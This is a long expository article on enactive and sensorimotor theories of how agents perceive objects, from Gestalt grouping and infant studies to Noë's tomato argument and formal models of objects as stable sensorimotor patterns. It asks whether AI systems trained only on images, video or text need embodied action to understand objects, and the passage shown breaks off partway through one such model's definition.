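# Enactive accounts of objecthood and whether AI systems need embodied action to understand objects

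## What it means for an agent to have objects

Enactive accounts of objecthood are theories in philosophy and cognitive science about how an agent comes to have objects, which are bounded things that last and that count as the same thing when the agent meets them again. These theories share the idea that an agent gets from a flow of sensation to a world of cups, tables and doors through what it does and how its sensations change as it acts. They were first developed for humans and other animals, but they now also bear on a dispute about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can understand the objects they describe when, as is true of many, they have learned about objects only from pictures, video or text, without ever moving anything.

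Suppose a brown book hides the middle of a white cup on a table, leaving the handle visible on one side and a curve of china on the other. To see these two white patches as one cup, an agent has to separate them from the table and the book, join them across the gap, and assume the hidden middle is there. If someone slides the book along until it covers the whole cup, the agent has to keep treating the cup as present, which psychologists call object permanence. When the book is removed, the agent has to recognize the cup as the same one as before, and adults do all this without noticing.

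### Objects in the world and objects for an agent

Philosophers disagree widely about what an object is. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) survey some of their answers in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*. One view is that everything is an object. Another is that an object such as an apple is just a collection of properties such as red, tasty and juicy. Some philosophers hold that there are no objects at all, and others that there is exactly one, the "blobject", of which everything is a part. Rutar and colleagues set this dispute aside and ask what an object is to an agent. That question is about perception and behaviour, so experiments can help answer it. For example, a psychologist can test whether babies expect a hidden toy to stay put to learn what babies ordinarily take for granted, and the result doesn't depend on which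 metaphysical view is right.

Objecthood in this sense is whatever makes something count as one object for a given agent. It can differ between two agents facing the same table. An agent can also have objects while being wrong about them, as when an infant has quite false expectations about cups. The question is practical for a machine that starts with no knowledge of the world, and *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience* (2016) calls even defining an object for such an agent "not a trivial problem".

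### Grouping, expectation and use

Rutar and colleagues draw three core capabilities from several lines of cognitive science research on object understanding, and they describe all three for agents that can see. Perceptual grouping, the sorting of a scene into units, comes from Gestalt psychology. Max Wertheimer varied simple displays and noted which elements people saw as belonging together. Elements tend to group when they are close together, look alike, enclose an area or continue one another's line. The overarching principle, "good form", is that people see whichever arrangement is most regular. In the cup example, the two white patches group because they look alike, and the parts of the rim on either side of the book group because they continue the same line. No single cue has proved essential, though some combinations give a stronger impression of an object than others. Grouping gives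 the agent a few units to track instead of many coloured points.

Young infants seem to pick out objects differently. At three months they rely almost entirely on the motion and depth of surfaces, although some experiments have found that they are also sensitive to proximity and connectedness. They see two touching things as separate once one moves against the other, but they see two stationary things side by side as one, even if the colours and shapes differ. When both ends of a half-hidden object move together behind a screen, infants see a single connected thing, just as readily when its visible surfaces don't match. A three-month-old would therefore probably see one cup if someone slid it back and forth behind the book. In these displays the object moves while the baby watches, so the findings show that movement matters for seeing objects but leave open whether the perceiver's own movement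 does.

Rutar and colleagues draw on developmental psychology for what they call behavioural grouping, in which an agent picks something out as an object because it behaves like one. From very early on, infants expect a thing to keep its size and shape as it moves, to travel as a connected whole, to affect other things only by touching them, and to go on existing. By their first birthday, they also expect things to need support and to continue to exist when placed inside a container. Behavioural grouping still works when the book hides the cup completely and there are no visible parts to group. It also determines what would surprise the agent. If someone pulled the handle and the white curve on the far side of the book stayed where it was, the handle and the curve would turn out to belong to separate objects.

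Such expectations vary with the kind of thing. A viewer who loses sight of a bird behind a row of trees looks for it further along a steady path, but expects a squirrel to move in short, erratic jumps. Rutar and colleagues report an extreme version of this approach, which holds that static grouping is neither necessary nor sufficient for perceiving an object. They resist it because they think the theories explain different things. Expectations about motion explain well how we perceive a camouflaged animal, while grouping cues better explain the first stages of segmenting a scene.

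The remaining capability is recognizing affordances, a concept that enactive philosophers have adopted from James Gibson's ecological psychology. An affordance is a possibility for action that a thing offers to an agent with a particular body and abilities. The cup offers a thirsty person a grip and a drink. In Rutar and colleagues' example, the same cup offers a spider a refuge from a hungry toad when it is empty and a place to drown when it is full. Affordances explain why the cup appears as something to reach for and why the hand goes to the handle. Their contribution to the cup's being *one* thing is less clear. Gibson never specified exactly how identifying an affordance relates to perceiving an object, and later researchers tried to establish this through experiments on grasping.

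These capabilities depend on one another. To predict how something will move, an agent must already have marked it off from its surroundings, and a unit that could never play a part in anything the agent does seems to be an object only in a weak sense. Rutar and colleagues' main complaint about AI benchmarks is that they cannot detect when a system lacks this integration. Only affordances, however, involve the agent's own actions by definition. On the face of it, an agent could group surfaces and predict their behaviour without acting, though enactive theorists deny that perception can be separated from action so neatly.

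### Enactivism and its strands

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term "enaction" in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). *Introduction* (Ward, Silverman and Villalobos, 2017) recounts how the book combined cognitive science and evolutionary biology with Buddhist thought and phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. Varela, Thompson and Rosch proposed that an organism "brings forth" a world of significance through its activity and its history of dealings with its surroundings. They were arguing against the view that a mind collects information about a ready-made world and builds an internal representation of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* gives the example of sucrose, which has its chemistry whether or not anything eats it but is food only because organisms such as bacteria can metabolize it.

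Enactivism has since developed two main strands. The sensorimotor strand, developed by Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, is mainly a theory of perception. In *Precis of Action in perception*, Noë (2006) holds that to perceive is to understand, implicitly, how one's movements change what one senses. For example, a cup fills more of the visual field as the viewer leans in, and its outline changes as the viewer walks around it. The other strand starts from the idea that living things produce and maintain themselves, a process that Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana called autopoiesis, and so things can go well or badly for them. Enactivists call this self-maintaining organisation autonomy, and they think it gives an agent its own standards of success and failure. On this view, the cup stands out from its surroundings because it is relevant to something the agent needs.

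Mendes Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, thinks the sensorimotor strand needs the biological one, because patterns of movement and sensation do not by themselves explain why anything matters to the perceiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* includes a further strand, radical enactivism, whose proponents want to remove all representational explanations from cognitive science. Mendes Gonçalves regards radical enactivism as a critique of other theories because it offers no positive account of its own.

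### Three claims about necessity

Enactivists often make two claims together, one about what cognition consists in and the other about where it comes from. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) paraphrases the 1991 book as holding that cognition *is* embodied action, and that cognitive structures *emerge from* an organism's perceptually guided interaction with its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes both claims in its short definition of enactivism, as the view that cognition "emerges from or is constituted by sensorimotor activity". For objects, one claim can be true without the other, and a more modest claim often accompanies them.

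The constitutive claim is that understanding an object partly consists in acting on it, or in being able to. The same encyclopedia explains constitution with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of the scone. Likewise, the claim is that action is part of understanding, not just a cause of it. A person would refute this claim if they had permanently lost every capacity to act but still took the cup behind the book to be one lasting thing on every test anyone could devise. A person sitting still would refute only a cruder version that requires action at the moment of understanding. Defenders might reply that the paralysed person keeps the know-how and has lost only the means of using it. But the more loosely they read "being able to act", the less the claim rules out.

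The acquisition claim is that an agent can come to understand objects only through its own action. On this claim, action may be needed to produce the understanding without being part of it. The paralysed adult is not a counterexample, because they may have handled thousands of cups before losing the use of their hands. A system trained only on video would be a counterexample if it dealt with new cases of hidden, colliding and returning objects as well as an agent that had learned by handling things. A robot that left the factory with its grasping skills and its understanding of objects already installed would also refute the acquisition claim, but not the constitutive claim.

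The practical claim is that action makes object understanding easier to acquire, or lets a learner acquire it with fewer resources, but is not necessary. It would be false if learners that only watched did as well across a fair range of tasks as otherwise identical learners that acted, given the same amount of data. It would also be false if the acquisition claim were true, because action would then be necessary.

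Much of the philosophical difficulty lies in moving from the claim that something causes a cognitive process to the claim that it is part of that process. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa call one version of this step the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to conclude that a process is part of a cognitive process because the two interact. They point out that a spinning bowling ball and the surface of the alley together knock down the pins, but the spinning does not extend into the alley. Defenders reply that they never meant to count every cause. When someone thinks by writing, the words on the paper prompt the next thought and that thought changes the next words, so the paper is part of a loop. The writing also makes the pencil scratch, but the scratching is not part of the loop.

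One test for telling the two apart, which *Beyond the ‘second brain’* applies to gut bacteria, is whether intervening on the supposed part changes the overall performance and intervening on the performance changes the part. The part's contribution must also be ongoing. By that standard, a childhood spent handling cups could be indispensable to seeing a cup now without being part of seeing it. In *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010) make a similar distinction. Interaction with others may be the context for understanding them, enable that understanding, or partly constitute it.

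Mendes Gonçalves argues that enactivism is always a constitutive claim, and that a "weak" enactivism, the view that the body and surroundings merely influence cognition, would be unstable. If that is right, evidence that acting speeds up learning, or even that no one learns without acting, favors enactivism but does not establish it.

### From watching to acting

Whether a learner acts is also a matter of degree. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) contrast data that people gather and label with data that an agent collects by interacting with its environment. They also object to learning once and for all from a fixed dataset. The first point is about who produced the data, and the second is about whether the learner can still add to it. Pezzulo, Vosgerau and colleagues, writing on cognitive development, likewise distinguish two senses of "active": sensorimotor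 activity and exploration on one's own initiative. Distinctions like these give five conditions.

| Learning condition | What the learner has to go on | The cup and the book |
|---|---|---|
| Still images | Separate views, with no before and after | Colours, outlines and overlaps |
| Video | How scenes change over time | The cup disappears behind the book and comes out again |
| Video with recorded actions | The changes, plus what some other agent did | The cup slides, and the data include the push |
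| A record of the learner's own past actions | What its own body did and what it sensed next | Its earlier pushes and grasps, failures included |
| Live action | Observations that depend on what it does now | It can lift the book and look |

Learning from still images, video, or video with another agent's actions is passive, since the learner's own actions did not produce the data. Among the systems that Rutar and colleagues survey, MONet learned to split rendered scenes into objects from images alone, and SOLV learned to do so from video. Agents in the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated arena with tasks modelled on experiments in animal cognition, learn actively by moving about and observing the results. Learning from a record of one's own past actions falls between the two, because the data fit the learner's body and senses but the learner cannot act again to test a guess. Text is harder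 to place because it reports actions and their results without the sensations that went with them, but learning from text that other people wrote is still passive.

Success from video, with or without a record of another agent's actions, would count against the acquisition claim, but success from records of the learner's own actions would not. Failures are harder to interpret. If a system that has seen only still images cannot cope with the hidden cup, it may have lacked exposure to movement, which video would have supplied, so its failure is little evidence about the need for action. Comparing neighbouring conditions, with the same kind of learner and a similar amount of data, would help show what was missing.

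## The sensorimotor account of seeing an object

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë give the most detailed defence of the constitutive claim as it applies to seeing. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), they proposed that "seeing is a way of acting", and they answered many critics in the same journal issue. Noë later developed the idea in his book *Action in Perception* (2004).

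Like Varela, Thompson and Rosch, O'Regan and Noë reject the view that perceiving consists in building an inner picture of the world. They accept that the brain stores visual information, but they argue that no inner picture, however good, would explain why anyone has an experience. The retina already holds an excellent image of a person's surroundings, and that image does not by itself make the person see.

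### How movement changes what the eyes receive

O'Regan and Noë imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster scrambles the control cable, so the lights and dials stop making sense. The engineers can recover by pressing buttons and levers and noting which readings change, and how. The brain, on this analogy, has a similar problem, because nothing about a nerve signal marks it as coming from the eye or the ear. But signals from the eye and ear respond differently to movement. Closing the eyes blanks out the input from the retina but doesn't affect sounds, while turning the head changes the delay between the two ears. O'Regan and Noë use the term "sensorimotor contingency" for a regular way in which sensory input changes when the agent moves or acts.

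Some sensorimotor contingencies depend on the structure of the eye. For instance, when the gaze moves above a straight line, the line's image bends across the curved retina. Others depend on objects and their positions in space, and these are the ones that matter for objecthood. As a viewer approaches or circles a cup, its apparent size and outline change, and parts of its surface come into view while others disappear. Grasping the cup involves different regularities, because a hand has no viewpoint and can feel most of the surface at once.

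O'Regan and Noë identify a thing's visual shape with "the set of all potential distortions" it undergoes as it or the viewer moves. The set is infinite, but the brain can extract laws from it. For example, if the eye moves along a very long straight line, the line keeps falling on the same receptors, so the pattern of activity in the brain stays the same. This would be true even if the fibers of the optic nerve were scrambled. The brain could therefore register that the line is straight without forming a straight image of it. Other researchers have since given such laws a mathematical form.

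Perception requires more than sensorimotor contingencies. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, distinguishes the physical law that ties a turn of the head to a shift in the image from an agent's "attunement" to that law. O'Regan and Noë speak of mastery, and they illustrate it with a missile that homes in on an aircraft. When the missile turns left, the target's image shifts to the right, and a working guidance system adjusts to this. A broken one still receives the camera's pictures but cannot use them properly.

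In people, this mastery is practical. Hardly anyone could describe how the look of a curved surface changes as their eyes move over it, but people with new glasses notice when the changes are slightly wrong. To see an object, the viewer must also be using this mastery at that moment. A person has mastered the contingencies of thousands of things, but sees a tomato only while using the ones that apply to it.

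### The unseen side of a tomato

Only the near side of a tomato on a table reflects light to the viewer. A carefully placed hollow half-tomato would send the same light to the eyes. Yet the viewer seems to see a whole tomato with a far side. Noë calls this perceptual presence, meaning that an unseen part of an object seems to be there even though it does not affect the senses. When a book blocks the middle of a cup, the middle is present in the same way.

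He explains it by the viewer's practical grasp of how movement would change the view. Leaning left would reveal a little more of the left side and hide some of the right. The viewer doesn't have to lean or picture the far side. O'Regan and Noë take a similar example from Donald MacKay, whose work was their main inspiration. A blind person who holds a bottle without moving their hand gets little sensation from it but still feels a bottle, because they are ready for the glass to narrow if the hand slides up and for the rough edge of the label if it slides down. A pitcher looks different from a bottle partly because turning it would make a handle appear and disappear.

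The account also has to explain why people do not see many things they know about. Someone who has just shut a tomato in a box knows how to bring it back into view, but doesn't seem to see it. O'Regan and Noë answer that blinking or moving the eyes does not change how the boxed tomato affects the senses. In their reply to critics, they name two features that distinguish seeing from knowing. "Bodiliness" means that moving the body changes the stimulation coming from the thing. "Grabbiness" means that a sudden change in the thing draws the perceiver's attention. A book on the table has both features, while a book in the next room has neither. The far side of the tomato seems to fall in between, since a small head movement changes where it begins, but a fly landing there would not draw anyone's attention. That fits their remark that people see, or "almost" see, a partly hidden object.

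The puzzle predates cognitive science. In lectures of 1907 Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, said that we see a thing one profile at a time, and that with each profile we anticipate others we would see if we moved our eyes, head or body. In the 1940s Maurice Merleau-Ponty described the perceiver's sense of the unseen sides as a bodily familiarity, closer to knowing how to reach for something than to judging it. Noë names both as forerunners and shares Merleau-Ponty's idea that seeing is like touching.

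The argument from the tomato to the constitutive claim has seven steps:

1. From any one place, the eyes receive light from only part of the tomato's surface.
2. The tomato nevertheless looks whole, and this belongs to the experience of seeing it, not to a conclusion the viewer draws afterwards.
3. The light alone cannot explain this, because a hollow shell could reflect the same light.
4. The explanation is that the viewer grasps how the view would change with movement.
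5. This grasp is practical knowledge of what the viewer's own movements would bring.
6. The grasp does not merely cause the tomato to look whole. Looking whole partly consists in the viewer's having and using it.
7. Seeing an object as a whole therefore partly consists in sensorimotor knowledge.

Noë extends the conclusion from whole objects to all perception. Nobody disputes the optics, but the argument runs into trouble when it moves from expectations about changing views to knowledge of one's own movements, and then from a cause of the experience to a part of it. Since the argument proposes the best explanation of how things look, a rival explanation that left out the viewer's movement would undercut it. Experiments are unlikely to settle the matter directly, because O'Regan and Noë present their account as a general framework that no single result could verify, and they grant that other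 theories can explain each finding separately.

Their conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because it concerns only what a viewer would see when they moved. A viewer can look around a tomato without acting on it.

### Acting, being able to act and knowing what action would bring

The phrase "seeing is a way of acting" suggests that a person who sees must be moving, and parts of the 2001 article support that reading. O'Regan and Noë write there that an animal must be exploring its environment to see. In reply to their critics, however, they write: "It is not our claim that action is necessary for experiencing." They instead require knowledge of how movements affect the senses. Noë hedges in the same way when he ties what people perceive to what they do "or what we know how to do". He later renamed the view "actionism" and again defined perception as an activity of exploring that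 uses sensorimotor knowledge.

If the theory required movement at the moment of seeing, nobody could see while holding still. If it required the ability to move, a completely paralysed person could not see. Knowing how movement would change sensory input is a much weaker requirement, which a person holding still and a paralysed person can both meet.

| Who is looking at the tomato | Moving now | Able to move | Knows what movement would bring |
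|---|---|---|---|
| Someone walking around it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone holding eyes and head still | No | Yes | Yes |
| An adult who has become completely paralysed | No | No | Yes, if the know-how survives |
| Someone who has just put on goggles that swap left and right | Yes | Yes | Not for left and right |
| A system that has only ever watched, and predicts new views | No | No | Disputed |

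O'Regan and Noë write that a paralysed person can see, provided that she once had some control over her visual input. This condition adds the acquisition claim to the constitutive claim, but the acquisition claim does not follow from the constitutive one. If seeing a whole tomato consists in having certain knowledge, it should not matter how the viewer acquired that knowledge, unless there is only one way to acquire it. Noë thinks there is only one way, because people can test the patterns, and so learn them, only by moving themselves. That is an empirical claim, and the tomato example provides no evidence for it.

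The terms "knowledge" and "mastery" are also problematic. Mendes Gonçalves discusses Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's argument that a theory based on the perceiver's knowledge may bring back the internal representations that enactivists wanted to avoid. Noë replies that this knowledge is a bodily capacity, not stored content. But in 2001 he and O'Regan had granted that the laws of sensorimotor contingency "must surely be represented". Mendes Gonçalves adds that even know-how could be an internal mapping from stimuli to responses. He warns that without an account of how perceivers gain mastery and what counts as having it, the word could mean little more than success at perceiving.

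### People who hold still and people who cannot move

People can see a good deal without moving their eyes. In experiments by Mary Potter, viewers picked out a target picture from a series that changed every 125 milliseconds, which is too fast for an eye movement. O'Regan and Noë respond that people can recognize familiar pictures from only a few telltale features. Tatjana Nazir and O'Regan taught people to tell apart three unfamiliar symbols resembling Chinese characters, each of which vanished as soon as the viewer's eyes moved. Learning took hundreds of trials, and afterwards people often failed to recognize a symbol that appeared as little as half a degree from where they had learned it.

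This is good evidence for the practical claim but poor evidence that seeing consists in moving, because people did eventually learn the symbols. It also can't show what someone who had never moved their eyes could learn, since these viewers had moved theirs all their lives.

Noë also points out that images fade when an optical device holds them fixed on the retina. He infers that perceivers need at least some movement of the eyes or body. In *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, Prinz (2006) replies that people see such an image perfectly well before it fades, and that the fading would in any case show only that movement affects vision. He compares vision to a lamp with a motion sensor, which shines only when something moves, although its light is not made of movement. On this evidence, Prinz seems to be right.

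Aizawa (2019) argues in *Is perceiving bodily action?* that research on eye movements does not support the idea that perceiving is bodily action, and that research on paralysis strongly challenges it. His cases include total locked-in syndrome, in which a conscious person cannot move even the eyes, and neuromuscular blockade, in which a drug stops nerves from activating the muscles. If people in these states still perceive, perceiving is not bodily action in any ordinary sense.

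Noë replies that most paralysed people still turn their eyes and heads, and many move about in wheelchairs, but this doesn't cover total paralysis. He also replies that people keep the know-how after losing the ability to move. This covers every case, but it requires giving up the idea that Aizawa attacks. The constitutive claim survives in the weaker form, on which seeing partly consists in knowing what sensory changes movement would bring.

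Prinz supports the point by listing conditions that leave sight intact, including spinal injuries, paralysis of the eye muscles and the wasting of the motor cortex in Lou Gehrig's disease. Noë can say that the knowledge survives in each case, but after enough such cases a reader will want to know what losing it would look like. He does say that a perceiver with no sensorimotor knowledge at all would refute him, and he offers a thought experiment to show that there could not be one.

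In one thought experiment, a person has lost sight, hearing and all sense of their body's position and movement, but their skin still works. Someone presses a warm spoon against their thigh. Noë thinks the person would feel warmth without perceiving a warm *thing*, and might not even feel the warmth as being on the thigh. This is plausible for someone who has only touch to go on. It is less obvious that an inert viewer with good eyes, watching a tomato roll across a table, would also fail to perceive an object.

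### Vision for grasping and vision for recognizing

Brain damage can separate seeing what a thing is from using sight to handle it. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale describe a patient, D.F., who could not tell blocks of different widths apart. When they asked her to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, her answers were unrelated to the real width. When she reached out to pick up a block, her grip opened to the right size well before her hand arrived.

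People with optic ataxia, caused by damage to the parietal cortex, have roughly the opposite problem. They can describe where an object is and how it is tilted, but they reach to the wrong place and do not turn their hands to fit it. Milner and Goodale conclude that vision has two largely independent systems. The dorsal stream runs to the parietal cortex and guides action, while the ventral stream runs to the temporal cortex and supports recognition and conscious sight.

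If seeing a cup partly consisted in being able to pick it up, people with optic ataxia should have trouble seeing cups. Noë replies that he never claimed sight is for guiding action. A patient whose hand misses the cup may still know that it will look larger as she leans towards it. For the same reason, he does not cite the existence of a visual system devoted to action as support for his view, or treat D.F.'s accurate grip as evidence that she has the knowledge seeing requires.

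The reply meets the objection, but it means that reaching and grasping, the most obvious ways of dealing with a cup, are no longer part of what it is to see one. Prinz also objects on anatomical grounds. The brain areas known to register what a sight means for movement are in the dorsal stream, which is thought to work outside awareness, and he finds no evidence that the ventral stream does the same job. A defender could answer that steering a hand differs from anticipating a change of view. The defender would then need evidence that conscious vision depends on anticipating the effects of one's own movements, and these patients do not provide it.

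### Expectations that are only visual

Prinz mainly objects that the expectations in the tomato argument might have nothing to do with movement, since the visual system could simply predict how the rest of the surface looks. He also doubts that the far side is part of the experience. A person who found a hollow shell would be surprised, but this would show only that they had an unconscious expectation. And if the sight of a tomato does prepare people to grasp it from all sides, this may only be an effect of seeing it, just as imagining the taste of ice cream is an effect of seeing ice cream.

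The boxed tomato is a fair answer to Prinz's doubt about experience. People would be just as surprised to find *that* tomato hollow, yet they don't seem to see it, so perceptual presence must involve more than an expectation. His suggestion that the expectations are purely visual is harder to answer. Prinz points out that Noë often treats movement of the viewer and movement of the object as if they were the same. Someone who sits still while a tomato turns on a plate sees every side, and could learn how each view changes into the next without moving. O'Regan and Noë's own definition of shape covers both kinds of movement. Prinz adds that there are good models of how the brain recovers an object's form when neither the viewer nor the object moves, such as Irving Biederman's theory that people recognize solid shapes from the way edges meet in a flat image.

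The best enactive reply appeals to the viewer's own movement. O'Regan and Noë hold that seeing a thing as *stationary* consists in knowing that its image would shift one way if the eye moved left and the other way if it moved right. The view of a tomato can change in the same way whether the tomato turns or the viewer walks around it, and a perceiver who could not tell these apart would not know whether the tomato had moved. Prinz could accept this and still treat information about the viewer's movements as one more input to vision, which helps cause the viewer to see a stable object but is not part of the seeing.

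Prinz also objects to the way the theory describes contingencies. A rule of the form "make this movement and you will have that sensation" mentions a sensation, which must then be something apart from the movement. To avoid this, he thinks, Noë would have to reduce sensations themselves to possible movements. But Noë doesn't need this reduction, because he accepts that there can be sensation without sensorimotor knowledge, as in the case of the warm spoon. In his view, that knowledge turns sensation into the perception of things.

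### Which body, and whether any

*Sensorimotor chauvinism?* (Clark and Toribio, 2002) accepts most of the account but questions its apparent consequence that every difference in sensorimotor contingencies makes a difference to conscious visual experience. This would mean that a viewer whose eyes moved slightly differently would see a slightly different tomato, and that only a creature with a human body could see one as humans do. O'Regan and Noë reply that it depends on the level of detail. At a coarse level, very different bodies can share the same patterns, which is why they say that blind people using a device that turns camera images into vibrations on the skin can see, in a limited sense. At the finest level, they accept the consequence. They don't specify which level matters for seeing a tomato as one whole thing, but a fairly coarse one seems enough.

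In *Pressing the Flesh*, Clark finds the same tension throughout work on embodiment. Some theorists think the fine details of a creature's body shape the nature of its mind, while others treat the body as an equal partner with the brain and the world.

The body matters even less if shifts of attention count as actions. Several critics suggested this in 2001, and O'Regan and Noë were willing to include "flicks of attention", even though no muscle moves. Naomi Eilan, in her half of Clark and Eilan's *Sensorimotor skills and perception*, likewise proposes that attention explains what is active about seeing. A totally paralysed person would then count as active in seeing, but so, perhaps, would anything that could direct its processing to one part of an image. O'Regan and Noë therefore insist that the sensory quality of seeing still depends on the effects of bodily movement.

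Ned Block objects by imagining someone who is paralysed and almost completely blind. He argues that so few sensorimotor contingencies would govern her remaining vision that a programmer could put them all into a laptop, yet the laptop would obviously not have her experiences. O'Regan and Noë reply that the laptop would contain the contingencies without having mastered them. Mastery is familiarity with how stimulation varies as one's body moves, and they find it difficult to see how a machine without a body could have that. The laptop also lacks thought and attention. Clark and Toribio's example of a ping-pong robot seems to them too simple to have visual experience, but they would attribute at least a primitive form of it to a robot that used its sensorimotor mastery in a thoughtful and adaptable way.

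A laptop with a few stored rules is easier to dismiss than a system that has never moved but can predict how the tomato would look after any given movement. The system might have learned to do this from film shot by a moving camera. If sensorimotor knowledge consists in making such predictions correctly, the system has it, and seeing a whole object requires neither a body nor a history of acting.

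An enactivist can reply that prediction is not know-how, just as someone who could state exactly how a bicycle responds to every lean might still be unable to ride one. That person's lack of know-how would show when they tried to ride, but it is much less clear what the motionless system would get wrong about the tomato. The totally paralysed adult cannot use her know-how to move either, and Noë counts her as a perceiver. Unlike the system, she used to move, but that is a fact about how she acquired her knowledge. For this difference to matter, an enactivist would have to show either that nobody can gain such knowledge without moving or that hers is still of a different kind, perhaps because it would guide her eyes again if they recovered.

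## Objects defined as stable patterns in an agent's interactions

Some researchers have tried to define, in equations or a computer program, what it means for an agent to have an object. They start from the idea that an object is something that stays stable while the agent keeps moving and sensing. By applying such a definition to a simple simulated agent, they can see what counts as an object under it and how much the agent's own action contributes.

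### Objects as fixed points

Heinz von Foerster, who worked in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, proposed an early version of the idea in *Objects: Tokens for (Eigen-)Behaviors* (1976), a talk for the psychologist Jean Piaget's eightieth birthday. Piaget had described a child's interaction with a thing as a cycle in which the child's observations affect its actions, and its actions affect what it observes next. Von Foerster wrote this cycle as two functions, with movements depending on sensations, m = M(s), and sensations depending on movements, s = S(m). Each sensation s therefore leads to the next, S(M(s)). He then asked where this process ends up if each result is fed back into it.

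His simplest example is the operation "divide by two and add one". Starting from 4, it gives 3, then 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Both sequences approach 2, and the operation turns 2 into 2. This happens because each step halves the distance to 2:

(x/2 + 1) − 2 = (x − 2)/2

After ten steps, a sequence that began at 4 is about 0.002 away from 2, and the starting number has almost no effect on the result. Mathematicians call a value that an operation leaves unchanged a fixed point. Von Foerster called it an eigenvalue, or an eigenbehaviour when what repeats is a way of behaving.

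He proposed that an object is a "token" for a stable behaviour of this kind. On this view, a baby who turns, mouths and looks at a cup settles into a routine in which each grip brings the expected sight and feel, and the cup, for the baby, is the stability of that routine. The mathematics fits some features of objects well. After a small disturbance, the value returns to 2, much as a cup remains the same cup when the baby holds it a little differently. Fixed points can also be separate from one another even when the possible starting values are continuous, just as distinct things stand out from a continuous flow of sensation.

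Another of von Foerster's examples, exp(cos x), ends up alternating between about 2.445 and 0.464 when applied repeatedly. It also has a fixed point near 1.303, but even the slightest disturbance from that value grows. Some operations have no fixed point. He illustrates this with the sentence "This sentence is composed of … letters", which no number word makes true.

The analogy between objects and fixed points leaves out most of what makes something an object. The number 2 has no edges, and convergence on it does not explain how an agent separates a cup from the table. A stable routine also need not involve handling an object, as when a baby rocks back and forth with empty hands. In *Eigenform*, the mathematician Louis Kauffman finds it "enlightening and frustrating" that, at a sufficiently abstract level, every repeated operation has a fixed point. If fixed points are that common, having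 one cannot distinguish objects from everything else.

The notation also does not separate what the cup contributes from what the rest of the world contributes. Replacing the cup with a bottle changes the function S, but S covers everything about how the surroundings respond to a movement. Kauffman says the idea does not deny an underlying reality from which objects come. Füllsack and Riegler (2017), in *Thinking in eigenbehaviors as a transdisciplinary approach*, go further and suggest that what people call reality could be a collection of such stable forms. Von Foerster said he had made his case only suggestively, and that making it rigorous would take more work.

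### Four meanings of sensorimotor contingency

Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies*, separate the parts that von Foerster had combined. They use different variables for the environment, the body's position, the sensors, the agent's internal state and its motor commands, and equations for how each depends on the others. The equations form a loop in which the sensors affect the internal state, which drives the motors, which move the body, which changes what the sensors receive.

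They use these variables to distinguish four things that researchers had been calling sensorimotor contingencies, and illustrate the four with a person feeling how soft a sponge is.

| Term | What it describes | The sponge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor environment | How sensory input would change with any possible movement | Closing the fingers increases the pressure on the skin |
| Sensorimotor habitat | The paths an agent takes when its sensations guide its movements | This person squeezes until the sponge resists, lets go and squeezes again |
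| Sensorimotor coordination | A reliable pattern in those paths that helps with a task | The distance the fingers travel before the sponge resists tells soft from hard |
| Sensorimotor strategy | A way of organizing coordinations that the agent prefers by some standard | Someone with thousands of sponges to sort squeezes each one only once |

A researcher finds the sensorimotor environment by cutting the link between the agent's internal state and its motors, then varying the motor commands freely. Most of O'Regan and Noë's examples, such as the line that bends across the retina, are regularities of this open loop, and they hold however the movements are chosen. The other three kinds exist only in a closed loop, where what the agent senses affects what it does next. The distinction also clears up the case of the broken missile, which O'Regan and Noë had credited with an "ineffectual mastery".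 For Buhrmann and colleagues, the missile may still fly in stable patterns, but these are not coordinations because they do not help it track aircraft.

Buhrmann and colleagues simulated an agent that moves around a ring and meets narrow and wide bumps. It has a single distance sensor, and its tiny neural network receives only the rate at which the distance reading changes. Because the bumps vary in height and position, a single reading is not enough to identify a bump as narrow or wide. The researchers used simulated evolution to adjust the network until the agent approached narrow bumps and avoided wide ones.

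The successful agent approaches both kinds in the same way. At a narrow bump it swings back and forth on one side of the peak and gradually settles close to the top, while at a wide bump it moves away. The network never tends towards standing still, but pushes the agent either forwards or, more slowly, backwards, depending on the current input. Near a narrow bump, the agent's own movement keeps switching the input between values that push it forwards and values that push it backwards, which sustains the swing. Near a wide bump, the agent doesn't get far enough for this cycle to start.

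This is close to a working example of von Foerster's eigenbehaviour, because the agent responds to a narrow bump with a stable pattern of movement and nothing in its network stores the bump's shape. On the dispute about whether mastery requires internal representations, Buhrmann and colleagues conclude that a perceiver's readiness for the far side of an object could consist in tendencies to move and respond, shaped by past experience, without any stored description of that side.

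The model makes that possibility clearer but gives it little support. The agent distinguishes two shapes while they are in front of its sensor, and a tendency to swing is enough for that. Objecthood requires more, but the agent never has to keep track of a bump that disappears or treat a bump that has moved as the same one.

### Objects as sets of reliable transitions

Alban Laflaquière and Nikolas Hemion's *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience* defines objects for an agent that begins with no knowledge of itself or the world. The agent can set its motors to different positions, read its sensors and store the results. Its only drives are to explore at random and to predict what it will sense.

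They assume that an object is rigid and that it can move or turn up in different surroundings. An agent that senses one part of an object can then predict what it would sense after a given movement, wherever the object happens to be. For example, an agent that sees the cap of a bottle can predict that moving its gaze down will bring the label into view. They write an object as

O = {{sᵢ}, {Δmᵢⱼ}}, where P(sᵢ, Δmᵢⱼ, sⱼ) ≥ α for every i and j

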